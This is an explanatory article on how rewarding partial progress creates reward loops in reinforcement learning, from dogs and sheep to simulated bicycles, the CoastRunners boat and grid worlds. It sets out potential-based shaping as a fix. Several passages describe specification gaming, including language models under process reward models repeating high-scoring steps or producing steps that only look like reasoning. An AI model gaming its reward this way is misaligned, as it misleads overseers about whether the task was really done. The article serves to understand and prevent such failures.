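# How rewarding visible signs of progress traps learners in repetition

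## What does it mean to reward progress, and why do overseers do it?

Rewarding progress means giving a learner some of its reward for trying hard, heading in the right direction or completing part of a task, before it has finished the whole task. Parents, teachers, animal trainers and the engineers who train AI systems do this, usually because a beginner who gets no reward until the end may never get there. A known side effect is that a learner can keep producing signs of progress for as long as these bring rewards, without finishing the task.

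*People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) uses a hypothetical dog called Fido to show how rewarding progress can go wrong. Fido's owner wants him to walk along a path into the house and keep off the flowerbeds, so she gives him a biscuit every time he moves towards the house along the path. If Fido takes the biscuits as hints about which moves are right, he ends up indoors. If he just wants as many biscuits as possible, he does better to walk up the path, wander back without penalty and walk up it again, and he never goes in. The owner can prevent this by giving him biscuits only when he enters the house, or by punishing the backward moves enough to cancel the rewards for the forward ones. Ho and colleagues went on to test whether real people train virtual dogs as Fido's owner does.

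### The terms

Reinforcement learning, the study of how behaviour changes in response to reward, has a term for each part of this story. Fido is the *learner*, whose behaviour the reward changes; a pupil or a language model can also be a learner. His owner is the *overseer*, which is whoever or whatever gives the reward. A program that marks answers against a key is also an overseer. The *state* is the learner's situation at a given moment, here the tile of the yard Fido is standing on, and an *action* is something he can do from there, such as walking one tile to the left. His *policy* is his rule for choosing an action in each state, such as going towards the door when he is on the path and back to the path when he is in the flowerbed. The *reward* is a number that follows an action. Ho and colleagues use a scale from −1 to +1, on which praise might be +0.5 and an electric shock −1. An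 *episode* is one attempt at the task, from when Fido sets off until he goes through the door or his owner gives up for the day.

A learner that maximises reward looks beyond the next biscuit. It maximises the *return*, which is the sum of all rewards from now on, with later rewards usually counting for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁, r₂ and r₃ are the rewards for the next three steps, and γ (gamma) is the *discount factor*, a number from 0 to 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. At γ = 0.9, a biscuit one step later counts as nine tenths of a biscuit. At γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts, and the learner is called *myopic*.

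Some arithmetic shows why Fido paces. Suppose he stands four steps from the door, each step towards it earns one biscuit, nothing extra waits inside, and γ is 0.9. Walking straight in earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73, or about 3.4, and ends the episode. Stepping forward and back forever earns a biscuit on every second step, which is worth 1 + 0.81 + 0.66 + …, or about 5.3, so pacing is the better policy. A sequence of actions that returns the learner to where it began with a net gain in reward is a *reward loop*. Such a loop can exist only if the task has several steps and the learner can get back to an earlier state. If the whole task is to press a lever once, Ho and colleagues note, a learner that collects rewards and a learner that reads them as hints behave alike.

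### Why not wait for the finished task?

Giving the dog biscuits only at the door would remove the loop, but it wouldn't help a dog that has never gone in. A beginner acts more or less at random. If a task takes twenty correct choices in a row, each between two options, the beginner will succeed by luck about once in a million attempts. Until then it gets no reward whatever it does, so it has nothing to learn from.

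*The Essential Dynamics Algorithm* (Martin, 2004) notes that on complex problems, the chance that a random beginner reaches the goal can be "vanishingly small". The widely used solution was already *shaping*, which Martin defines as adding small rewards for partial progress. In one of Martin's tests, a simulated bicycle had to reach a goal a kilometre away and fell over if it leaned more than 12 degrees. The progress reward shrank as the bicycle leaned further or pointed further away from the goal. The program fell between 40 and 60 times before it could stay up for a whole ride, and after one such ride it went straight to the goal in close to the shortest possible time. So progress rewards can work very well, despite their dangers.

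Twenty years later, engineers meet the same problem when they train language models on tasks with right and wrong answers. In a common method, the model attempts one problem several times, and training strengthens whatever the better attempts did. If every attempt scores zero, none is better than the others, so training has nothing to strengthen. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, describes a run in which the reward stayed at exactly 0.000 for 156 training steps. The software worked correctly, but the task was far beyond the model. Less extreme cases are common. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), a model failed all eight of its attempts on 823 of 5,584 maths training problems, about 15 per cent.

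It is not entirely clear whether progress rewards fill that gap. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* also reports training a model on the 1,758 problems that it had solved at most three times in eight. One version was rewarded using the answer key, and another using scores for each step from a judge that never saw the answers. On new problems, the step-scored version beat the original model at every level of difficulty, but it did worse than the version trained on answers at three of the five levels. The comparison is a little unfair to step scores, because on more than 900 of the training problems the model sometimes succeeded, so the answer key could be used to reward it. Still, the result suggests that rewarding a few real successes can teach a model more than regularly rewarding estimated progress.

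In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) gave a small language model a map with a central point and ten branches, each ten points long, and asked for the route from the centre to a named tip. The model never found one. They then rewarded progress by having a second, more capable model try to finish the route from each intermediate point, and crediting each step according to how much it changed that helper's chance of success. With helpers that solved 65 and 85 per cent of the maps, the learner received a non-zero signal on roughly half its steps or slightly more, but its success rate stayed at zero. Its answers often degenerated into repeating the same characters or words until they filled the available space. Prakash and Buvanesh suspect that the helpers worked too differently from the learner for their scores to be useful to it, so the repetition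 may not be a reward loop in Fido's sense. The same family of methods worked on a much smaller map, which the model could already solve about a fifth of the time.

The model did learn the hard task when its training included an equal share of easier maps, each with five branches of five points, and rewarded only correct answers. The choice of easier map mattered. When the easier maps had only two branches, the model learned to check two branches and guess. When the branches were only two points long, it learned to look the answer up in the list of connections. Neither habit helped on the hard task.

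### The second half of shaping

Easier tasks let learners earn rewards early, while still rewarding only correct answers. Animal trainers usually keep the task the same, but set a low standard for reward and then raise it. *How to Teach Animals* (1951), an article by the psychologist B. F. Skinner, was the first publication to call this procedure "shaping". Skinner explains how to teach a dog to touch a cupboard handle with its nose. If the dog just sits, the trainer first rewards any movement, then only turning towards the cupboard, then only moving nearer, and then only movements that bring the dog's nose close to the handle. This should take a beginner about five minutes. To teach a dog to hold its head high, the trainer picks a horizontal line on the far wall, rewards the dog whenever its head rises above the line, and then picks a higher line.

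At each stage, the overseer starts rewarding a closer approximation of the target behavior and stops rewarding the previous one. People remember the first part. Lumen Learning's *Reinforcement*, a textbook page, states the full rule, including "stop reinforcing earlier steps". Yet its example for students, a plan for a ten-page paper, only lists steps to reward: opening the document, writing a paragraph, writing a page, finishing the draft, and handing it in. A student who followed the list but forgot the rule could be rewarded every evening of the term just for opening the document.

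A sheep's training shows why it matters to stop rewarding the old standard. *Training Petting Zoo Sheep to Act Like Petting Zoo Sheep* (Fernandez, 2020) describes Fauna, who fled from people, so the trainer rewarded her by leaving when she came close enough. Over some two dozen sessions, the required distance switched back and forth between 3 metres and 1.5 metres, and Fauna typically came only as close as that day's rule demanded. The old standard would have kept her at 3 metres for good. Raising the standard too fast also failed. When the next step was to eat from the trainer's hand, Fauna made no progress in two sessions. Fernandez, by now using food as the reward, then raised the standard one step at a time, and by the end Fauna let the trainer brush her in 29 of 30 trials. This is one animal, and shaping was not the only method that worked at that zoo. Oatis, another sheep with a record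 of avoiding people, let the trainer brush him once food arrived every 15 seconds, whatever he did.

The evidence for the speed of shaping is also partly showmanship. *The World's First Look at Shaping* (Peterson, 2001) reports that Skinner had trained a pigeon to bowl in 1943 but had probably never trained a dog when he published instructions for doing so. A magazine writer challenged him to prove they worked, brought him a Dalmatian named Agnes and asked him to get her to run up the wall. Skinner put stripes on the wall and rewarded jumps at higher and higher stripes, and within twenty minutes Agnes was running up it. Peterson adds that Skinner was lucky with the breed, because Dalmatians jump anyway.

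Overseers can reward progress without intending to. Skinner describes a busy mother who stops answering her child's quiet calls and answers the loud ones, so the child gets louder. She grows used to that level and responds only to something louder still, teaching the child to be annoying as efficiently as if she had set out to. The child's behaviour changes because she stops answering the quieter calls.

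Fido's owner does the opposite and never stops rewarding any stretch of the path. Ho and colleagues point out that a teacher can always get rid of a reward loop by cutting the rewards for intermediate steps, which amounts to the second half of the trainer's rule. But the owner has to cut all of them. If the last step before the door still earns a reward, Fido can pace on the doorstep to collect it. The loop ends for good when the owner rewards only going in. The cupboard task doesn't have this problem because touching the handle is itself the task, so a dog that keeps touching it until it is full has done what the trainer wanted.

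Engineers adopted the term "shaping" but often left out the withdrawal of earlier rewards. Martin defines it as giving small rewards for partial progress and doesn't mention stopping them, and the progress reward in the bicycle experiment stayed the same throughout training. A fixed reward is convenient because nobody has to watch the learner and decide when to raise the standard. But the design of the reward must then provide whatever protection the rising standard gave.

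### Repetition and imitation

Overseers reward different things as progress. Some reward effort, such as the hours a pupil sits at a desk or the length of a model's written reasoning. Others reward direction, as with Fido's steps and the bicycle's heading, or partial results, such as a finished paragraph or a captured chess piece. Effort is the easiest to observe but the most loosely tied to the goal, since a pupil can sit for hours without writing anything. Direction is better evidence, but a learner that can turn back can be rewarded twice for covering the same stretch. Partial results are more reliable because they last, as a written paragraph does. But a learner can still collect extra rewards if it can undo a result and produce it again, or if the overseer rewards every new paragraph whether or not the essay needs it.

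Fido's failure is repetition. Every step he takes towards the house is real, and his owner sees it correctly, so watching him more closely would not help. She would need to keep track of where he has already been and stop rewarding him for covering the same ground. The other way to fail is imitation, where the learner produces the appearance of progress without the substance. If a teacher praises pupils for looking busy, a pupil can keep the pen moving whenever the teacher walks past. Keeping track of past work does little against this because every page is new, so the teacher has to read what the pupil writes.

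Repetition is the usual problem with virtual dogs and simulated vehicles, where the overseer can observe each movement exactly and the learner can go back and make it again. Imitation is more of a risk with students, and with AI systems whose reward comes from a model of human preferences, because the overseer cannot fully check the work it judges. Language models can do both when their reward comes from a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution. They may repeat a step that scores well, or write steps that look like reasoning but do not help solve the problem.

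## When does going in circles pay better than finishing?

Fido did better to pace partly because no extra reward waited for him indoors. His owner might try to stop him by leaving a steak in the hall. Whether that works depends on how big the steak is, how long a lap of the path takes and how heavily Fido discounts the future. A much smaller task can show how these factors trade off.

### A corridor of five cells

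The cells are numbered 0 to 4. The learner starts in cell 0, and the episode ends when it enters cell 4. It earns 1 for each step towards cell 4 and nothing for each step away. When it reaches cell 4, it earns a task reward of 10 in addition to the 1 for the last step.

Suppose the learner is in cell 3. Stepping into cell 4 earns 11 and ends the episode. The alternative is to step back to cell 2 for nothing, forward to cell 3 for 1, back again, and so on forever. A reward comes on every second step, so the return is

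γ + γ³ + γ⁵ + … = γ / (1 − γ²)

At γ = 0.99, pacing is worth 49.7, far more than finishing. At γ = 0.9, it is worth only 4.7, so the learner does better to finish. The two options are equal near γ = 0.956.

The best plan for a learner with γ = 0.99 is to walk straight down the corridor to cell 3 and only then turn back, because every forward step earns 1. Its first three steps are the same as those of a learner that goes on to finish.

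A larger task reward can make finishing better than going in circles, but the reward needed rises with γ. It must exceed 48.7 at γ = 0.99 and about 499 at γ = 0.999. So an engineer who raises γ to help a learner plan over longer tasks may bring back a loop that the task reward used to outweigh.

A time limit helps less than it seems to. Without discounting, a learner that starts in cell 3 with 100 steps earns 50 by pacing until time runs out, far more than the 11 it would earn by walking straight to the goal. A learner that knows how many steps remain can earn 60, by pacing for 98 steps to earn 49 and then walking to the goal for another 11. Because this learner does reach the goal, an overseer who checked only for arrival would miss the pacing.

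### When another lap is worth it

The same comparison works for any loop. Say a lap takes k steps and brings the learner back to the state it started from. Let L be the discounted reward it collects on the way:

L = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ

Let F be the return from finishing straight away from that state. If the learner does one lap first and then finishes, it gets L + γᵏF. So the lap is worth doing when

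L > (1 − γᵏ)F

The right-hand side is what the learner loses by finishing k steps later. In the corridor at γ = 0.99, the learner gains 0.99 from a lap starting at cell 3 and loses 0.22 from the delay. At γ = 0.9, it gains 0.9 and loses 2.09. After a lap, the learner is back where it started and faces the same choice, so if one lap is worth doing, so is the next, and it never finishes. Without discounting or a time limit, the learner loses nothing by delaying, so any loop with a net gain beats any task reward, however large.

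This condition determines which behaviour earns more reward, but a learner still has to discover the loop. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) argues that a very good learning algorithm might find an intricate way to exploit a slightly wrong reward, while a poorer one would miss it and stay closer to what the designer wanted. The paper gives no measurements for this. The corridor supports part of the claim, since the learner that paces is the one that gives more weight to the distant future. Better search also matters, because some loops need precise timing that a clumsy learner would never find.

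Ability can also help a learner finish. With γ = 0.9, a poor learner that has never reached cell 4 may pace because it has found nothing that earns more, and a more capable one would find the cell. Greater ability brings behaviour closer to whatever earns the most reward, so it makes looping more likely only when the loop earns more than finishing.

In *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues describe an experiment in which a learner got worse with training. The learner started in the top left corner of a 20 × 20 grid, with the goal in the bottom right. Each move right or down earned a reward of 1, and reaching the goal earned a separate reward. An episode ended at the goal or after 10,000 steps. They ran the experiment 50 times, for 100 episodes each, with a discount factor of γ = 0.99. As training went on, the learner discovered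 a reward loop and reached the goal less and less readily.

Their formula rewards choosing "right" or "down" in every cell, including cells against a wall. If pushing against the wall leaves the learner where it is, as in most grids of this kind, then it can earn 1 at every step by repeating that move, which is a loop one step long. At γ = 0.99, this is worth 100, about twice as much as pacing.

Not every loop does harm. In a second task, Harutyunyan and colleagues had a learner balance a pole on a moving cart, and gave it extra reward for pushing the cart towards the side where the pole was leaning. The aim was to keep the pole balanced for as long as possible, so a learner stuck in a loop was doing more or less what they wanted. But the reward was slightly off, because a learner that held the pole perfectly upright would earn none of the extra reward, which gave it a reason to let the pole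 lean.

### The bicycle, the soccer robot and the boat

The best-known early case is a simulated bicycle that Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained to balance and then ride to a goal, in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*. In their first experiments, they rewarded it for riding towards the goal and did not punish it for riding away. It rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. Roughly half of each circle heads towards a distant goal, so every lap added to its total reward. They later corrected the problem, but this is an observation from early runs, not a controlled comparison of two rewards.

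In the 1998 passage, which Klassen (2016) quotes directly in the slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, the bicycle was rewarded for riding towards the goal. A later retelling by Parr (2024), in the lecture slides *Shaping*, has the designers rewarding it for balancing, and the bicycle going in circles because turning towards the goal risked a fall. That could also happen, since a bicycle rewarded for every moment upright has little incentive to end the ride.

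Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell recounted the anecdote of the soccer robot in their 1999 paper on shaping, and Parr retells it. The designers wanted the robot to score goals and added a reward for getting the ball. The robot then "vibrated" beside the ball, touching it again and again, and never tried to score. The mechanism is plausible, but the anecdote doesn't include reward values or a number of runs, so it can't show how often this happens.

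OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a learner trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which players earn points by hitting targets along the course. OpenAI used the game's score as the reward, assuming that a high score would mean finishing the race. Instead, the learner found a lagoon where the boat could turn in a wide circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to arrive just as they reappeared. The boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the track, but it still scored on average 20 per cent higher than human players. According to OpenAI, this was more than a boat could score by completing the course normally.

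Krakovna and colleagues fairly describe the targets as a shaping reward that changed the best policy, but this makes the case sound more like the corridor than it is. The game gave no direct reward for progress around the course, and OpenAI added none. Circling in the lagoon only had to earn more points than hitting targets on the way to the finish. A large reward for crossing the line might have changed the outcome, though with a discount factor γ close to 1 it would have had to be very large.

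### Charging for steps away

One fix, which Fido's owner could also use, is to penalize moves away from the goal. In the corridor, subtracting 1 point for each step back makes a lap worth zero without discounting. At γ = 0.99, a lap that begins with the forward step still earns 0.01 points, far too little to make up for finishing later.

The penalty for going back has to match the reward the learner can earn again by doing so. If a slide carries the learner from cell 3 to cell 0 in one step for a penalty of 1, walking back up earns 3, so the learner again gains 2 per lap. The overseer could prevent this by setting the slide's penalty at 3, one for each cell lost. Potential-based shaping uses this idea, tying every reward and penalty to the learner's position.

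Penalties can also discourage a detour that the task requires. If the door to cell 4 needs a key from cell 0, a learner in cell 3 has to take a penalty of 3 before it can earn anything. A far-sighted learner will accept this, but a short-sighted one will stay where it is.

*Bicycle Acrobatics with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rewards a robot bicycle for riding toward the goal and penalizes it for riding away. The reward is proportional to the cosine of the angle between the robot's direction of travel and the direction of the goal. With the weight the designers chose, the reward per step is 1.5 for riding straight at the goal, 0 for riding at right angles to it, and −1.5 for riding directly away. At a constant speed, the gains and losses cancel on any route that returns to its starting point, so the 1998 bicycle's circles would earn no net reward.

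But the cosine doesn't depend on speed, so a robot that rode slowly towards the goal and came back quickly would spend more time being rewarded than penalized. This may not matter in practice, because the same robot receives a larger reward for being close to the goal. It also receives 10 at every step for being "alive". This bonus is harmless if the episode continues after the robot arrives, but if arrival ended the episode, the robot would have a strong incentive to stay away.

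### Paying for each milestone once

Another fix is to reward each cell only on the first visit. The corridor then has 4 points of progress reward in total, and once the learner has collected them, pacing earns nothing. The boat would also have run out of rewards in its lagoon if the targets had not reappeared.

Reward functions written by a language model provide the clearest recent example of what happens without such a rule. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to write progress rewards for small grid worlds. In one of these, DoorKey-8×8, a learner has to fetch a key, unlock a door and walk to a goal. One function gave the learner 0.02 for every step forward, so fifty steps added up to a whole point. The learner walked in circles to collect this reward and solved the task in about 5 per cent of episodes. Learners solved 2.3 per cent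 without any progress reward, and all of them with rewards that people had written and tuned by hand.

Wang and colleagues let the reward function keep a record during each episode, so the language model could write bonuses that the learner can receive only once. Even a sensible milestone, such as picking up the key, needs this record, because the learner could otherwise drop the key and pick it up again for a second bonus. They argue that repeated bonuses are more dangerous because they can favour longer episodes, though a one-time bonus can still change which route a learner prefers.

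The corridor shows how much damage that second effect can do. Suppose a side room off cell 3 gives a reward of 1 on the first visit. Going in and out delays the finish by two steps, which lowers the learner's discounted return by only 0.22 at γ = 0.99, so the learner takes the detour, then comes back and finishes. A one-time bonus can delay the learner, but it can prevent finishing only if it leads somewhere the learner can't return from, or if the overseer keeps adding new milestones.

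In practice, the learner also needs to know which milestones it has already collected. Otherwise the same cell sometimes earns 1 and sometimes nothing, for no reason the learner can detect, and it may keep returning to cells that will never earn a reward again.

Most reward functions that the language model wrote didn't fail this way, though results varied enormously. On DoorKey-8×8, learners trained with its first attempts succeeded 58 per cent of the time on average, but some nearly always succeeded and others almost never did. Wang and colleagues then trained learners with every combination of five reward functions and five random starting points for training. The choice of function accounted for an estimated 96 per cent of the variation, with an uncertainty range of 66 to 100 per cent.

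Warning the language model about common mistakes helped. In KeyCorridor, another of the grid worlds, learners reached 11.5 per cent success when the model revised its function using only the training figures, and 70.7 per cent when it also had a standing list of typical failures. The list covered other errors besides repeated rewards, so the difference can't all be attributed to loops. More capable models that had such a list from the start often needed no second attempt. On DoorKey-8×8, learners averaged 91 per cent with the first functions from Claude Opus 5 and 99.5 per cent with those from DeepSeek V4 Pro.

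### Charging for every step

If the overseer cannot tell which steps go backwards, it can apply a small penalty to every step instead. In the corridor, a lap takes two steps and earns 1, so without discounting, a penalty of 0.5 per step cancels that reward exactly. Each forward step still earns a net 0.5, and the learner has no reason to delay.

If the penalty for each step is too small, going in circles still earns points. In an example by Klassen, every step loses 1 point and each step in the right direction earns a bonus of 3. Going forward and back earns 3 and loses 2, a net gain of 1. Without discounting, a learner gets more reward by circling indefinitely than by collecting the 100 points at the goal. The penalty would have to be 1.5 to cancel that gain.

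The step penalty has to match the highest reward per step of any loop in the task. The slide from cell 3 to cell 0 creates a loop that earns 3 in four steps, so the corridor with a slide needs a penalty of 0.75 per step. An overseer who doesn't know all the loops will be tempted to set the penalty high to be safe.

But a high step penalty can make failing early attractive. Suppose a corridor is so long that a beginner rarely reaches the end, and each step carries a penalty of 0.75. A beginner that moves at random goes forward about half the time, so it loses 0.25 per step on average, or 25 over an episode of 100 steps. A pit beside the starting cell ends the episode with no penalty, so jumping in immediately gives the best result the beginner has found so far. If it settles on that, it stops exploring and never learns that walking to the end would have earned far more.

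### Fading the rewards out

A programmer can imitate the second half of the animal trainer's rule by multiplying every progress reward by a weight that falls from 1 to 0 during training. Once the weight reaches 0, the learner gets only the task reward and no longer gains anything by going in circles.

The loop may survive for a surprisingly long time while the progress reward is being faded out. In the corridor at γ = 0.99, pacing from cell 3 beats finishing until the weight falls to about a fifth. A learner that has spent most of its training going back and forth may have little experience of cell 4, and if it has also stopped trying new actions, it may keep pacing after the reward has gone. Fading the reward too early leaves the learner waiting for a lucky success again. Parr also questions whether constantly adjusting the reward is practical with robots and algorithms.

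One way around the timing problem is to make progress rewards matter less once the learner succeeds. Andre and Teller did this in *Evolving Team Darwin United* for a simulated soccer team in the 1998 RoboCup competition. They bred teams of programs over many generations and scored them on a ranked list of achievements. The list started with getting near the ball and kicking it, followed by keeping it in the opponents' half. Scoring goals ranked near the top, and winning the match ranked above that. Each item outweighed everything below it combined, so once a team could score goals regularly, the smaller rewards hardly affected its total.

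The kicking score depended on the ball rolling out of kicking range, so a player couldn't raise it by tapping the ball on the spot. Each of the lesser scores also had a ceiling. Without one, a reward could keep growing until it outweighed the items ranked above it. Ranking still does little for a team that has never scored, so Andre and Teller made each team score on an empty field within 30 seconds before it could go on to harder matches.

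A cap on progress rewards would not by itself make the corridor learner finish promptly. If the overseer stopped all progress rewards after a total of 9, a learner with γ = 0.99 would pace until it had collected them and then walk in. This delay is still much better than never finishing.

### Checking a task for loops

In a small task, an overseer can look for loops before training starts. They write down every state and every move between states, with the reward for each move, then list every route that returns to its starting point without visiting any other state twice. Longer loops are combinations of these. The list also includes moves that leave the learner in the same state. The state must include anything that affects the reward, such as whether a target has reappeared or whether the learner has already collected a bonus.

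Adding up the rewards around each loop shows which loops give a net gain. The table lists these totals for the corridor with the slide, without discounting. The column for one-time rewards gives the total after the learner has visited every cell on the loop.

| Loop | Steps | Original reward | Charge of 1 per step away | Cost of 0.5 per step | Each cell paid once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward one cell and back | 2 | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
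| Cell 0 to cell 3, then down the slide | 4 | +3 | +2 | +1 | 0 |

All three repairs work on the short loop, but with two of them the long loop is still worth more than finishing. At γ = 0.99, with the penalty for steps away, sliding and climbing forever from cell 3 is worth about 49, while finishing is worth 11. With the per-step penalty, the values are about 25 and 10.5.

A loop with a positive total is a problem only if that total exceeds what the learner loses by finishing later, L > (1 − γᵏ)F. At γ = 0.9, the slide loop with the original reward is worth about 7.1 from cell 3, so the learner finishes anyway. Parr's stricter rule for the undiscounted case is that the progress rewards around every loop should add up to exactly zero. The learner then gains nothing by looping, and it isn't penalised for a detour that brings it back to the same place.

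The number of loops grows very quickly with the size of the task, and even a 20 × 20 grid has too many to list. For a grid of that size, a computer can still calculate the best policy directly, and the overseer can check whether it reaches the goal. In larger tasks, such as a boat race, the overseer usually has to train a learner and watch for signs of a loop.

Wang and colleagues tried an automatic version of this. After a short training run, their program raised a warning if the average reward was above 0.5 but the success rate was below 20 per cent. The learner that walked in circles fits that pattern, but so does a learner that is making useful progress and hasn't succeeded yet. On KeyCorridor, success rose from 71 to 100 per cent when they switched the warning off, though they ran each version only three times. Simulated running tasks have no finish line, so the recorded success rate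 was always zero and the warning appeared after every trial. The language model responded by removing parts of the reward that had been working.

A more direct check would be to record where the reward comes from. A learner making real progress should collect reward in new places as training goes on, while one caught in a loop gets most of it from the same few moves.

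## Which progress rewards leave the best behaviour unchanged?

Matching a penalty to each loop works in a five-cell corridor, but nobody can list every loop in a large task. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) describes a family of progress rewards that can be added without ever changing which behaviour is best, so the loops don't need to be listed.

The overseer first gives every state s a score Φ(s), its *potential*, which might measure how close the state is to the goal. When the learner moves from state s to state s′, it receives an extra reward on top of any task reward:

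F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

*Potential-based shaping* gives each state a score Φ and adds a reward F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for moving from state s to state s′, where γ is the learner's own discount factor. A move to a state with a much higher score is rewarded, and a move to a lower one is usually penalised. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that the same policies maximise the return with or without F. This holds even if the scores are badly wrong, though bad scores can slow learning. The guarantee is useful when the scores come from a model that interprets images, as in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026).

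According to *Reward Shaping*, a set of course notes updated in 2025, Porteus proved a similar result in 1975, earlier than the idea is usually dated, and called it the transformation method. Ng, Harada and Russell added a partial converse and traced some well-known failures of shaping to rewards of other forms.

### Why the extra rewards cancel

Follow a learner along any path through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, and discount each shaping reward back to the start:

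Step 1: γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)

Step 2: γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] = γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)

Step 3: γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)

Now add the lines. The term γΦ(s₁) has a plus sign in step 1 and a minus sign in step 2, so it disappears, and γ²Φ(s₂) disappears between steps 2 and 3. After n steps, only the two ends are left:

total shaping = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. The first term vanishes if the episode ends in a state with a potential of 0. It also vanishes if the path goes on forever, provided γ is below 1 and the potentials stay within a fixed range, because γⁿ approaches 0. In both cases, the total is −Φ(s₀), whatever route the learner took. If a time limit cuts the episode short, a small remainder is left.

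The learner can't choose where it starts, so shaping changes the return of every policy by the same amount. If one policy was 10 better than another, it still is. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) point out in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* that this argument holds for each path separately, so it also covers learners that see only part of their surroundings.

The same cancellation applies to individual choices. Let V(s) be the average return from following some policy from state s, and let Q(s, a) be the average return from taking action a in s first and then following that policy. V′ and Q′ are the same quantities with shaping added. The telescoping sum gives V′(s) = V(s) − Φ(s). With r for the task reward and E for an average over the states the action might lead to:

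Q′(s, a) = E[r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γV′(s′)]

= E[r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γV(s′) − γΦ(s′)]

= E[r + γV(s′)] − Φ(s)

= Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

The second line replaces V′(s′) with V(s′) − Φ(s′), and the two terms in γΦ(s′) cancel. The remaining term, Φ(s), doesn't depend on the action, so shaping lowers the value of every action in a given state equally, and the best action stays best by the same margin. Klassen adds that since this holds for any policy, near-best policies also stay near-best. A policy that falls 0.2 short of the best return without shaping still falls exactly 0.2 short with it.

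### The corridor with potentials

Suppose we remove the reward of 1 for each forward step in the corridor and keep the task reward of 10. The potential of cells 0 to 3 is the cell number, and the potential of the goal, cell 4, is 0. At γ = 0.99, the first three forward steps earn 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97. A step back from cell 3 to cell 2 earns −1.02.

From cell 3, stepping into the goal brings the task reward of 10 and a shaping reward of −3, so finishing is worth 7. A lap to cell 2 and back brings a reward of −1.02 and then 0.97 one step later, a net loss of about 0.06. Over endless laps these losses add up to 3, so pacing is worth −3. Finishing is therefore worth 10 more than pacing, the same difference as with no progress reward, when finishing is worth 10 and pacing is worth 0. Under the old reward for forward steps, pacing was worth 49.7 and finishing was worth 11.

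The table compares the two possible first moves from each of three cells, assuming the learner then goes straight to the goal.

| Cell | Forward, no shaping | Back, no shaping | Forward, with shaping | Back, with shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.80 | 9.61 | 8.80 | 8.61 |
| 2 | 9.90 | 9.70 | 7.90 | 7.70 |
| 3 | 10.00 | 9.80 | 7.00 | 6.80 |

With shaping, the numbers fall as the learner approaches the goal, because it has already collected part of its reward on the way. The final shaping reward of −3 cancels that part. For a learner that started in cell 0, the three earlier shaping rewards are worth 2.91 when discounted to the start, and the −3 on the fourth step is worth −2.91. If the overseer removed this deduction, the learner would gain from ending the episode close to the goal, even by failing there.

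A learner that looks ahead does better to finish, even though it is penalised at the moment it succeeds. With a task reward of only 2, the last step would bring a net loss of 1, but pacing forever would bring a loss of 3. Finishing is therefore better by 2, which is exactly the task reward.

### What a loop can still earn

The theorem guarantees that no policy can raise its return by looping. Single steps within a loop can still earn positive shaping rewards, as the step from cell 2 to cell 3 does. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) uses this distinction to correct a summary people sometimes give of the theorem, that "a loop earns no shaping reward".

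The total for a whole loop needn't be zero either. Khabibullaev and Dandekar give the exact figure for a loop of k steps that starts and ends in state s:

(γᵏ − 1)Φ(s)

This is zero if there is no discounting or if Φ(s) is 0. Otherwise its sign depends on the potential. Designers often use minus the distance to the goal, which would give cells 0 to 3 the potentials −4, −3, −2 and −1. A lap from cell 3 then earns about 0.02, and pacing forever is worth 1. This reward loop does no harm because the value of finishing also rises by 1, from 10 to 11, so finishing is still worth 10 more than pacing.

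The reason follows from the earlier test for whether a lap is worth doing, L > (1 − γᵏ)F, where F is the return from finishing straight away. With shaping, L becomes (γᵏ − 1)Φ(s) and the return from finishing becomes F − Φ(s). The potential cancels, leaving 0 > (1 − γᵏ)F, which is never true if finishing has a positive return. So if an overseer adds up the rewards around a loop and finds a small positive total under potential-based shaping, they can safely ignore it.

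Khabibullaev and Dandekar also tested what happens without a penalty for moving away from the goal. Their learner had to cross a 9 × 9 grid divided by a wall or a strip of lava with a single opening. One version received potential-based shaping, using straight-line distance to the goal. Another received a bonus whenever that distance shrank and nothing when it grew. Moving one cell forward and back took six actions, including the turns, and earned a bonus of up to 0.118. Repeating this endlessly is worth about 2, roughly as much as reaching the goal.

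None of the 20 learners with the bonus learned either task, and nearly all their test episodes contained loops. Learners with potential-based shaping reached the goal in 97 per cent of final tests with the wall and 61 per cent with the lava. Learners with no progress reward did better, at 100 and 76 per cent. Penalising moves away from the goal made the distance signal far less harmful in this experiment, but the signal still didn't help.

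### Can other progress rewards be safe?

Ng, Harada and Russell's converse applies to progress rewards that depend only on the learner's state, its action and the next state. If no choice of Φ gives such a reward the potential-based form, there is at least one task in which adding it makes a worse policy look best. The reward may still do no damage in other tasks.

The corridor's original reward of 1 per forward step does no harm at γ = 0.9 with a task reward of 10, because pacing is worth only 4.7, less than finishing. If the task reward were 3, finishing would be worth only 4, and the learner would pace. An overseer can check in advance whether the forward reward is safe, but only if they know γ and the size of the task reward.

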